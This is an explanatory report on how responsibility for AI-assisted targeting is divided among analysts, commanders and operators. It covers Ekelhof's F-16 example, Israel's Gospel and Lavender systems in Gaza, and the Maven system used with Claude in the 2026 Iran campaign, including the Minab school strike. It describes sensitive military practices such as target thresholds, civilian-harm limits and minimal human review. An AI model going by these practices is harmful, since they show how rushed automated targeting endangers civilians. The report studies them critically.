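# How operators and commanders share responsibility for AI-assisted weapons

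## Who decides what in an attack

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in attacks in two broad ways. Some AI software sifts intelligence and proposes targets, timings or weapons, and a person decides what to do with the proposal. Other AI software controls weapons that can select and strike a target by themselves once a person has activated them. In both cases, analysts and planners prepare the attack, a commander approves it, and an operator carries it out, often in different places and sometimes on different days. The question of how these people share the decision and the responsibility for it predates AI, and the answer depends on the kind of attack.

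The speed of AI-assisted targeting has made it urgent to settle who decides what in an attack. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a project built on AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting with AI may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). It matters who does the checking, because an analyst, a lawyer, a general and a pilot would each check something different, and the pilot might have no means of checking.

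### The people in the chain

The operator is the person who launches, releases or directly supervises the weapon, such as a pilot, a drone crew member or a missile controller. The supervisory authority consists of the commander and the planning headquarters, who choose targets, set limits, approve attacks and oversee operators. They do most of the work of an attack, long before anyone handles a weapon.

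Intelligence analysts do most of the work of targeting, roughly 85 to 90 per cent by Merel Ekelhof's estimate in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018). Her figure is a rough judgement, but she had talked to more than fifty practitioners and sat in on targeting courses and war games. The analysts study how the parts of an enemy system depend on one another, which can take months. An oil refinery, for example, has to be studied by someone who knows refineries, because bombing the wrong part could start a fire that endangers people living nearby. Staff then vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the place serves the enemy as recorded in its file.

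The staff then validate the target. They must be satisfied that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with both the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom troops may use force. They also consider whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they left it alone.

Planners match a weapon to the target and produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the attack will do to civilians and civilian objects. Software has helped with both tasks for years. Ekelhof mentions one program that estimates collateral damage and another that calculates the effects of weapons. The result is still an estimate, and the commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

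A legal adviser reviews targets and advises the commander, but does not make the decision. The number of reviewers required for a target varies between allies. In a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States said that its own doctrine requires a review by intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser, and declined to add the gender adviser NATO wanted.

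In the NATO process that Ekelhof describes, staff hold a meeting to present each finished target to a board of advisers and representatives of the air, land, sea and special operations forces. The commander then approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it, perhaps because the intelligence is insufficient. Approved targets go on a ranked list that also names the force responsible for attacking each one.

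Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack on a given target. A named commander may hold it or delegate it to a subordinate. Under the 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US doctrine for joint targeting (since revised), a target goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President when the expected collateral damage exceeds the threshold for that theatre. Under the same doctrine, a casualty estimate alone is not enough to authorise a strike or to send it up the chain of command.

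### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

That long preparation describes deliberate targeting, in which planners know of a target early enough to schedule an attack or hold one ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become open to attack, too late for the planned process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish the two mainly by time, with dynamic targeting usually falling within the current 24-hour period of operations. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building can turn out to be important at an hour's notice.

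Some attacks combine advance planning with searching on the day. Planners may prepare an attack on a mobile missile launcher in detail without knowing where it will be, so the attacking forces then have to find it. The same general standards of care with intelligence apply throughout, but a target that appears suddenly may reach the attack stage with much less information on file.

The attack itself follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Doctrine ties these steps to staffs and sensors more than to individuals, so the last column of the table shows only who usually performs each step.

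| Step | What happens | Who mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or troops detect something that may be a target | Intelligence staff, sensor crews, special forces |
| Fix | They identify it, locate it precisely and estimate how long it will stay open to attack | Intelligence staff, sensor crews |
| Track | They keep it under observation; if they lose it, they go back to fixing or finding it | Sensor crews |
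| Target | Staff check it against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon; someone with authority approves the attack | Operations staff, legal adviser, commander |
| Engage | Headquarters transmits the order, and the operator carries it out while controllers watch for changes | Controllers, operator |
| Assess | A first estimate of the damage, and sometimes a second attack after a confirmed miss | Operator, intelligence staff |

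The steps in an attack are less strictly ordered than they look in a table. Staff may carry out several at once, and a single aircraft with good sensors may carry out nearly all of them.

A planned attack goes through the same six steps in flight, because things change after the planning. By then headquarters has made most of the decisions, so the steps usually serve to confirm them and occasionally to change or cancel them.

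### A bomb through cloud

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof follows one such mission from briefing to damage report. The pilot of an F-16 fighter has orders to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer to a set of coordinates by GPS. It is night, with heavy cloud and rain. Ekelhof built the example largely from interviews, and it does not record a particular strike. No AI recommends anything in it.

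Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points to hit, the recommended number and type of weapons, and the weather forecast. It also includes the collateral damage estimate, which in this case is low, provided the attackers take the precautions the planners prescribed. Headquarters has therefore already decided that the compound is a lawful military target and that the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. It has also determined what should strike the compound and where. The pilot receives these conclusions and as much of the background as the mission requires.

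In the first of the six steps, "find", the pilot navigates to the weapon's envelope rather than searching for the target. The envelope is the area from which the bomb can reach the target. "Fix" ordinarily means identifying the target with sensors, but in this weather the pilot will typically not confirm it by sight and relies instead on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the checks that headquarters made. Tracking a compound takes no effort because it does not move.

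The target step would normally involve questions of law, policy and collateral damage. For this pilot, it means only loading the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact into the aircraft, if nobody did so before take-off. Where the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, it is not uncommon for commanders to let the operator strike without calling tactical command for further permission during the flight.

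Once the pilot enters the envelope, the bomb's computer signals the best moment for release and the pilot presses a switch, which aircrew call "pickling". The bomb then follows satellite signals to the coordinates. The pilot can often report only that the bomb hit, and somebody else has to find out what effect it had.

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis during the flight. Those tasks fall to the people who validated the target, who had the intelligence, the legal adviser and the time. To judge the attack afresh, the pilot would have to know what the compound is for, who is near it tonight and what its destruction would achieve, but the only information on these points in the cockpit is the package itself. A second legal assessment there would repeat the first one with less evidence. The pilot therefore trusts superiors to have briefed and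 validated properly, a computer to time the release, and a guidance system to take the bomb to the right place. Pilots still have legal duties, but those are a separate matter.

The pilot can still stop the attack by declining to press the switch, and might do so because of a fault in the aircraft or a coordinate that does not match the briefing. But if the army moved out of the compound last week and families moved in, the pilot would have no way to see that. An error in the headquarters file would go unnoticed until the weapon hit. This is why Ekelhof emphasizes vetting and the need for planners to keep updating their intelligence until the attack.

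The example assumes a fixed target, bad weather, a satellite-guided bomb and few civilians at risk. If the weapon instead needed a laser held on the target, and the day were clear, the crew would have to look at what they were about to hit. Ekelhof chose a routine mission in a crewed aircraft because many people assume that the operator has full control in at least that case. She concludes that control is spread over many people at many stages. Whether it should rest with the operator is still disputed.

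### When the target appears late

In a dynamic attack, the crew may know even less than the F-16 pilot. Ekelhof describes crews who are briefed only on where and when to fly. They receive the target in the air, with only the information they need to strike it effectively, and may not learn what kind of target it is or why it is being attacked.

The crew of an armed aircraft may also know more about a target than anyone else. If the aircraft has good sensors, the crew can find, identify and attack a target within minutes, with a much shorter round of coordination and approval, and what they see is then the most recent evidence available. Headquarters may still have information that the crew lacks, such as the no-strike list, the position of friendly troops, or an intelligence report that explains why men are digging at a roadside. There may be no time to combine what the crew and headquarters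 know.

Military doctrine gives authority to the people with the best information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply this idea to time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous or fleeting that the commander has marked them for immediate attack. The command post with the best information and a direct line to the crew should have the authority to plan and engage. The commander should decide as much as possible beforehand and state how much risk is acceptable, so that people on the scene can act without a long exchange of messages. The acceptable risk varies; to destroy a weapon of mass destruction quickly, a commander might tolerate more danger to civilians in a major war than in a limited operation.

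The U.S. Air Force expects enemies to jam or cut its communications, so it wants airmen at every level to be comfortable making decisions without contact with headquarters, based on what they know of the commander's intent. If contact were lost during an attack, the operator or a nearby junior commander would have to make judgements that a whole staff made for the F-16 pilot.

It is harder for outsiders to learn how this works in practice because the detailed American manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. Public accounts of who may approve what, and how quickly, therefore rest on general doctrine and on interviews such as Ekelhof's.

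### Software that advises and weapons that select

AI can be used at almost any point in this chain, and where it is used determines whose work it changes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

A decision-support system gives people information to act on. It may describe a situation, for instance by flagging one vehicle among thousands. It may also predict what enemy troops will do, or recommend a target or course of action. Armed forces can use such systems at nearly every stage of an attack, from drawing up target lists to judging the damage afterwards. Some systems reportedly recommend people as targets because their daily habits resemble those of known suspects.

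Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It operates only during the execution of an attack. People decide in advance what type of object it may strike, and the weapon applies that description to whatever its sensors detect. The bomb in Ekelhof's example has electronics but is not an autonomous weapon, because people chose the coordinates and the bomb only steers to them.

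Blanchard and Bruun think the difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters most when the machine is wrong. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it will attack that civilian unless something intervenes. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake does no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it, so the safeguard is that person's ability to doubt it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard.

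The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages it independently. Both modes use the same hardware, so whether the operator makes that decision depends on the setting and the orders, which are matters for commanders as much as for the crew.

In *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson defines two common terms for the human role, "in the loop" and "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's explicit authorisation before each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can engage without that authorisation, while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. Patriot's manual mode has a human in the loop, and its automatic mode has a human on the loop as long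 as somebody is supervising.

Neither phrase specifies which human. This hardly matters for a Patriot battery, where the person who authorises the shot is sitting at the console, but it matters a great deal when software nominates a compound on Monday, a commander approves it on Wednesday and a pilot bombs it through cloud on Friday night. That attack has a human in the loop, arguably several, but only those at headquarters were in a position to question the software's choice of target.

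### Authority, information and accountability

The question of who decides in an attack is therefore three questions, and the answer to each may be a different person.

Commanders can delegate the authority to approve an attack to the person in the cockpit, as they often do when the risk to civilians is low, and can take it back when the risk rises.

The person with the authority to attack may not have the information needed to decide. An F-16 pilot may be authorized to strike without asking anyone but be unable to see the target, while an analyst who knows more about the compound than anyone else may have no say in whether to bomb it. A commander can delegate authority in one sentence, but passing on knowledge requires a data link, a briefing and someone with time to absorb it.

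Simpson first holds the commander accountable if an attack goes wrong, because the software gives recommendations, not orders, and whoever adopts a recommendation answers for the consequences. But he points out that an AI system's most valuable advice may be the advice that looks wrong to an experienced officer. A commander who rejects it can defend that choice by the accepted standards of the profession, but gives up whatever advantage it offered. Following it means taking a risk for benefits that nobody on the staff can clearly see. Simpson argues that even with a human in the loop, several people may have to share responsibility, and some of the blame may not properly belong to anyone.

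## Limits set before the AI gives advice

Commanders and their staffs make many of the decisions behind an attack before software recommends a target. They decide which people and objects count as targets, what confidence level the software must reach to recommend one, how many civilians an attack may endanger, what someone must check, and how junior an officer may approve the attack. Air defence crews work under similar limits, called weapon control orders, which state when they may fire.

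These choices affect one another. A broad definition of a target and a low confidence threshold give people further down the chain more names to review and less time for each. A high limit on civilian harm means fewer attacks need a general's permission. The operator receives the targets that remain, usually as a place, a time and a weapon.

Unusually detailed public evidence about such limits comes from the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems in that war, Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) and Lavender. Most of the detail comes from Israeli soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously, and the IDF denies much of it.

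### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel looks for buildings and other objects. According to a *Washington Post* investigation that the NZ Herald republished, its algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. An analyst vets each possible target, and a senior officer adds the ones that pass to the "target bank", a store of targets ready for attack. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day.

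*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, made the Lavender software public, drawing on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned the characteristics of known members and searched for them in everybody else. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

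Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks Lavender probably used "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers train software on examples of the people they want to find and on a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. The software has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so a high score means only that someone resembles the examples.

The IDF describes both systems as aids to analysts. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It adds that being listed in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target. In a statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

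That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool for finding new terrorists and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also said people make the final decisions. He did not call the tool Lavender, but Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

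The two sides agree that both systems exist, that Israeli analysts used them, that neither system launched a weapon, and that people approved the attacks. The IDF accepts that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October. It also regards any member of Hamas's military wing as a lawful target, and at least one of the magazine's critical sources said the same. The two sides disagree about how far officers relied on Lavender's output, and about whether commanders fixed an acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance instead of judging each attack separately.

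### Who counts as a target

In Israel's earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the military could attack at home even with civilians nearby. Officers manually confirmed each commander's rank, found the address and worked out when the commander would be there. After 7 October, officers told +972 Magazine, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. Staff could research a few dozen commanders individually but not tens of thousands of junior fighters, whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war. The decision to pursue all of them therefore created the need for software to find them.

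Reporters for the *New York Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found a similar expansion. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that the definition of a target had grown to include lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

Commanders and developers also define targets when they choose the training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. Software trained this way will flag other people who communicate like civil defence workers. An officer who reviews one of the resulting names is unlikely to notice that the mistake began in the training data.

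The threshold determines how many rated people become candidates for attack. One of the magazine's sources, a senior officer it calls B., said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, but the number changed all the time, depending on where the army set the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering it would probably also have raised the share of mistakes, because people with lower ratings look less like known militants. The reviewing officer would simply have seen more names, including some the software would have left out the day before.

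B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. Five officers told Kingsley that the military encouraged many intelligence officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. The pressure may have started higher up. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) relays an account from +972 of a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets hit, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. If this second-hand report of a closed meeting is accurate, the approval process was limiting the number of attacks and Netanyahu wanted that limit removed.

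### What somebody must check

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it. Lavender's predictions had to be supported by two pieces of intelligence produced by people. Two people told the *Post* that the army cut this to one at the start of the war, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. Vetting a recommendation from either system could take from three minutes to five hours.

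The magazine's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. According to the sources, the army then trusted Lavender enough to let officers adopt its lists without examining the software's reasons or the raw intelligence. For alleged junior members, officers only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name, usually listening for a male voice, and felt that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

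This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but miss one he had given to his son or brother, which B. described as the most common kind of mistake.

Testing a sample was sensible because it gave commanders an estimate of the error rate across the list, which no officer could have worked out from individual cases. But the test could not show which names were wrong, and because the result applied only to the existing list, commanders needed a new sample once they moved the threshold. One source said officers treated mistakes statistically and went ahead even when they were unsure about a particular person. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against this use of probabilities in place of a legal assessment.

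The IDF describes the checks very differently. Its standing procedure requires a trained analyst to examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. An operational commander, who is never the officer who identified the target, then decides whether to strike. The IDF says these rules bar any technology from identifying targets in place of a person. It told the *New York Times* that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

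Kingsley found that the amount of checking differed from unit to unit, according to at least eight officers. In some units, officers confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing that person talk about a role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units an entry in Lavender was enough. Some units could therefore have been careless in practice even if the written procedure was strict.

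Of these claims, the reported orders on civilian harm have the best support, because the *New York Times* reporters reviewed military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their content. The check for a man's voice has some support from a person who told the *Post* that at certain times the army required no other corroboration. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work.

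### How many civilians, and who may approve

Israeli military protocols have four levels of risk to civilians. Level Zero forbids soldiers from putting any civilian at risk. Levels One, Two and Three allow up to five, ten and twenty civilian deaths in a strike. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership made Level Three the standard and authorized mid-ranking officers to use it. Kingsley describes several later changes.

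| Date | Limit on civilians at risk | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes five, rarely ten or more | Usually senior command |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in each strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters | Mid-ranking officers |
| 8 October | A further limit of 500 a day across all strikes | Mid-ranking officers |
| 10 October | No daily limit | Mid-ranking officers, for as many strikes as they believed lawful |
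| 5 November | More than 10 for a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat | Special permission |
| Late January 2024 | More than 10 in nearly all cases, except for the most senior Hamas commanders | Special permission |

The magazine's sources recalled that the early limit for junior members was 15 or 20 civilians. B. said it fell to five after a week and later rose again. The *New York Times* account does not include this change. Senior generals or politicians approved strikes on a few Hamas leaders, knowing the strikes would endanger more than 100 civilians.

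A senior officer attributed the delegation to the situation on 7 October. According to a summary of his remarks by the Israeli news site Ynet, the military believed that Israel's existence was at stake and wanted to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, which it could not do if senior command had to approve them all. The change let mid-ranking officers make a much larger decision without the second opinion they would once have had to seek. In the American campaign against Islamic State, by contrast, General Peter Gersten needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

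A limit of 20 protects people only if somebody can count how many are in the building. Officers often lacked the time to watch a particular building, so they relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its level before the war. They then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. The *Post*'s source described a similar formula with a traffic light, which turned green when a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less. Staff could then pass the building to a commander for a decision. A block that once housed 100 people could therefore show green with 25 still inside.

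On 16 November 2023 the military struck a house on the edge of Gaza City in what it said was an attempt to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Because most of the neighbourhood had since left, the formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of people, but relatives had moved in and 52 people were inside. Two survivors counted at least 42 dead. An officer using the formula's estimate could have kept within a limit of 20 while endangering more than twice that number.

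The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category and says its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. The legal rule on proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the acceptable level of expected civilian harm may differ between a strike on a brigade commander and a strike on a lookout. A preset number cannot account for that difference. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that such numerical cut-offs already push aside commanders' judgement and that the speed and scale of AI will make the problem worse.

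The effect of the limit depends largely on how officers understand it. They may treat 20 as the point at which they must ask a superior and still weigh every strike below it, or they may treat every strike below it as already approved. Military officials called the 500-a-day order a precaution to limit the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, said that mid-ranking officers could have read it as a quota.

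The pilot receives the result of all these choices as a finished order. Three of the magazine's sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save the expensive ones, so a person's place in the ranking also determined the weapon. The IDF says it chooses munitions to suit each target and its surroundings. In either case, the pilot could still call off the attack but could hardly know that the man in the house had qualified because of a lower threshold, or that nobody had counted his neighbours.

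### The scale of the review

The figures are disputed, but at 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At three minutes each, the shortest vetting time in the *Post*'s report, the review would take 1,850 hours, and at five hours each it would take 185,000. If the error rate is 10 per cent, 3,700 of the names are wrong.

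This calculation only illustrates scale. The list held 37,000 names at its longest, and the IDF denies that any such kill list existed. The reports do not suggest that the army attacked everyone on it, and one source said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two. The error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, for example, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 13 per cent. The staff were also checking for links to Hamas, a looser test than whether the law allowed an attack.

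An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, accepts that the figures are disputed but argues that the main problem remains even if they are wrong by a factor of ten. An army that uses AI recommendations on this scale needs a clear procedure for human approval, whether officers spent 20 seconds or 200 on each name and whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700. Reviewing 3,700 names at 200 seconds each would take about 206 hours, the same as reviewing 37,000 at 20 seconds each. With a fixed number of reviewers and a deadline, whoever decides the length of the list also decides how much time reviewers have for each person on it.

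### Who answers for the limits

If the magazine's sources are right, the people who set the limits seem mainly responsible. They knew the error rate from the sample and could foresee thousands of mistakes, while a reviewer saw one name at a time. They could also have raised the threshold or hired more reviewers. A commander who lowers the threshold contributes to every attack on the people it adds, not just to one attack, as an officer does by wrongly approving a name. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that how the army used the technology came down to human decisions.

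Generous limits can also make individual approvals look better than they are. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. An investigator who examined one strike might find a name above the threshold, a completed check and an estimate below 20, and conclude that the officer had done nothing wrong. To find the fault, the investigator would have to judge whether the threshold, the check and the limit were acceptable.

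But each approver still had a duty to check. Officers were permitted, not required, to endanger up to 20 civilians, and an officer who doubted a name could have asked for more evidence. The *Post* reports that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. Some units insisted on hearing a suspect talk about fighting for Hamas while others accepted an entry in Lavender, which suggests that officers had some choice. One fairly junior officer told the magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that it seemed a serious decision in retrospect.

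This reply shows that the approvers share responsibility, but not that they share it equally. A duty to check achieves little if the approver lacks the time or information to carry it out. Some senior officers had the same difficulty. The intelligence reports they received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of a human source, so the officers could not give the algorithm's findings extra scrutiny.

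How responsibility is divided also depends on whose account is right. If the IDF's account is right, an officer who approved a man as a target after hearing only his voice was breaking the rules, and superiors are responsible mainly for failing to notice or stop it. If the magazine's sources are right, superiors had removed the check, and they bear most of the responsibility for the predictable errors. Criminal liability is a separate question with stricter tests.

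Operators and commanders share responsibility for some failures. Before a strike, the air force was supposed to recheck its estimate of how many civilians were present, but it did not always do so. In mid-November 2023 it attacked a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last confirmed where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Somebody could have checked again that night, but eight officers told Kingsley that gaps of several hours were common because there were so many attacks. By December 2024, the reporters knew of only two officers whom the military had dismissed over the air campaign, both for overseeing a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.

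## How AI advice passes from planners to the operator

A pilot over Gaza received a target that other people had chosen, checked and approved. American forces pass targets down a similar chain with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's planning software. They relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that the United States began alongside Israel on 28 February 2026. On the first morning of the campaign, a missile strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American investigators traced the strike to old intelligence that nobody had corrected, even though it had passed through several people whose job was to check it.

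### From raw data to an order

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to help analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers trained models to spot objects of interest and alert the analyst. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave this history to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said good detection was not enough while analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens. The engineers then built the models into a single program for planning attacks.

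That program now combines data from surveillance, sensors, logistics and intelligence, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Much of the human work at this first stage is keeping records current. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible enemy locations, and each entry has a reference number and an agency responsible for updating it. If that agency falls behind, software that relies on the entry will use old information.

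Models also search imagery for objects. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this helps most with targets that move or that nobody has found yet. Models are not needed to detect a naval base that has been in the database for years.

While planners prepared for the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. It can also help staff plan each attack, including which munitions to use and how much fuel the mission needs. Staff assemble the plan by clicking and dragging items on a screen.

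Staff still have to vet each target, and legal advisers review it. A commander then approves it, usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

Finally, a unit receives the task. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how decision-support systems like Maven can automate this step. The software writes a target assignment in the correct format and sends it to the unit. It can also pass data into other military systems, so nobody has to retype it. That prevents copying errors, but it may also remove a person who would have read the order and asked a question.

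In 2022 a team of 20 at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Stanley says Maven and a related data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran. He says in one passage that the two systems cut targeting times from days to seconds, and in another that they cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours, presumably referring to different parts of the process. He does not give an error rate or say how long a person spent examining each target.

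American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Commanders therefore had to deal with a finished target every 86 seconds on average. Reviewers could spend longer than that on each one, because planners had drawn up much of the list beforehand and several people could work at once.

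### What generative models added

By early 2026, Maven also used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of its role vary. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised relevant documents. The New York Times (2026) reports that it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

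These accounts may describe the same process. If a language model picks a location from many reports and another program turns it into a ranked candidate, a journalist could reasonably say that either one suggested the target. But the difference matters for responsibility, because an officer who asked for a summary may not realise that it also narrowed the choice of targets.

Two people familiar with the combination of Maven and Claude told the *Post* that it had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. By March, the Trump administration was replacing Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Stanley says the Pentagon has deployed more than 60,000 AI agents for other work, and some of them give guidance on the law of armed conflict in place of manuals. He does not say whether anyone used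 these agents to approve targets in Iran.

A model's summary can leave out details that a reviewer might notice in the original reports. For example, if the latest report on a building is ten years old, an analyst who reads a summary instead of the reports will notice this only if the model included the date.

### What may be lost at each hand-off

Each person in the chain needs a shorter version of what the previous person knew, because a commander cannot read every report behind a thousand targets. The table shows what this shortening can remove. Public accounts do not describe exactly what appears on each Maven screen, so the last column lists risks, not documented faults in the software.

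| Hand-off | What the next person receives | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies to the target database | A location and a label such as "naval facility" | The source of the label and the date someone last confirmed it |
| Detection software to the candidate list | An object marked on a map | The model's confidence score and the other things the object might be |
| Candidate list to reviewing staff | A ranked set of targets | The options that the software ranked low or left out, and why |
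| Reviewing staff to the commander | A recommendation and a legal opinion | Analysts' doubts and warnings about old data |
| Commander to the unit | Coordinates, a weapon and a time | Most of the reasons for the attack |

Confidence scores are particularly easy to misread when several models work in sequence. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! that these targeting systems consist of different algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws. Suppose one model identifies a vehicle, a second links it to an enemy unit and a third rates the unit's importance, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time, but a reviewer who sees only the last model's score will think the figure is 90 per cent.

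Khlaaf also warns of automation bias, which researchers have tested in experiments.

A shared system could reduce some of the information lost between planners and the operator. Stanley says that Maven shows the same information to everyone from the deployed operator to the President, and that hundreds of people can work in it at once. An operator with access and enough time could perhaps look up the reasons for a target. But this only helps if the system contains the missing fact. If an entry is outdated, everyone who opens it will see the same old information, and their agreement may make it look more reliable than it is.

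An operator who receives only coordinates can catch some mistakes. A crew launching a cruise missile, for example, can find a wrong digit by comparing the coordinates in the weapon with those in the order. But if a planner has mislabelled a school as a military target, the coordinates will be correct and every check on them will succeed. To find that error, the crew would need independent evidence, such as a recent photograph, and permission to delay the launch while someone investigated. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, who was bombing through cloud, had the same difficulty even though no AI was involved.

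### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a two-storey building that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by the *New York Times* showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three new public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school was less than 100 yards from the base, but it had its own website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

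The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing of Iran began. The school had been calling parents to collect their children. One father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the *Post* that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. His account conflicts with the governor's time. He said two more blasts followed within seconds. He climbed through the rubble towards three girls trapped on the second floor but could not get them down. His sons, aged seven and eight, were among the dead.

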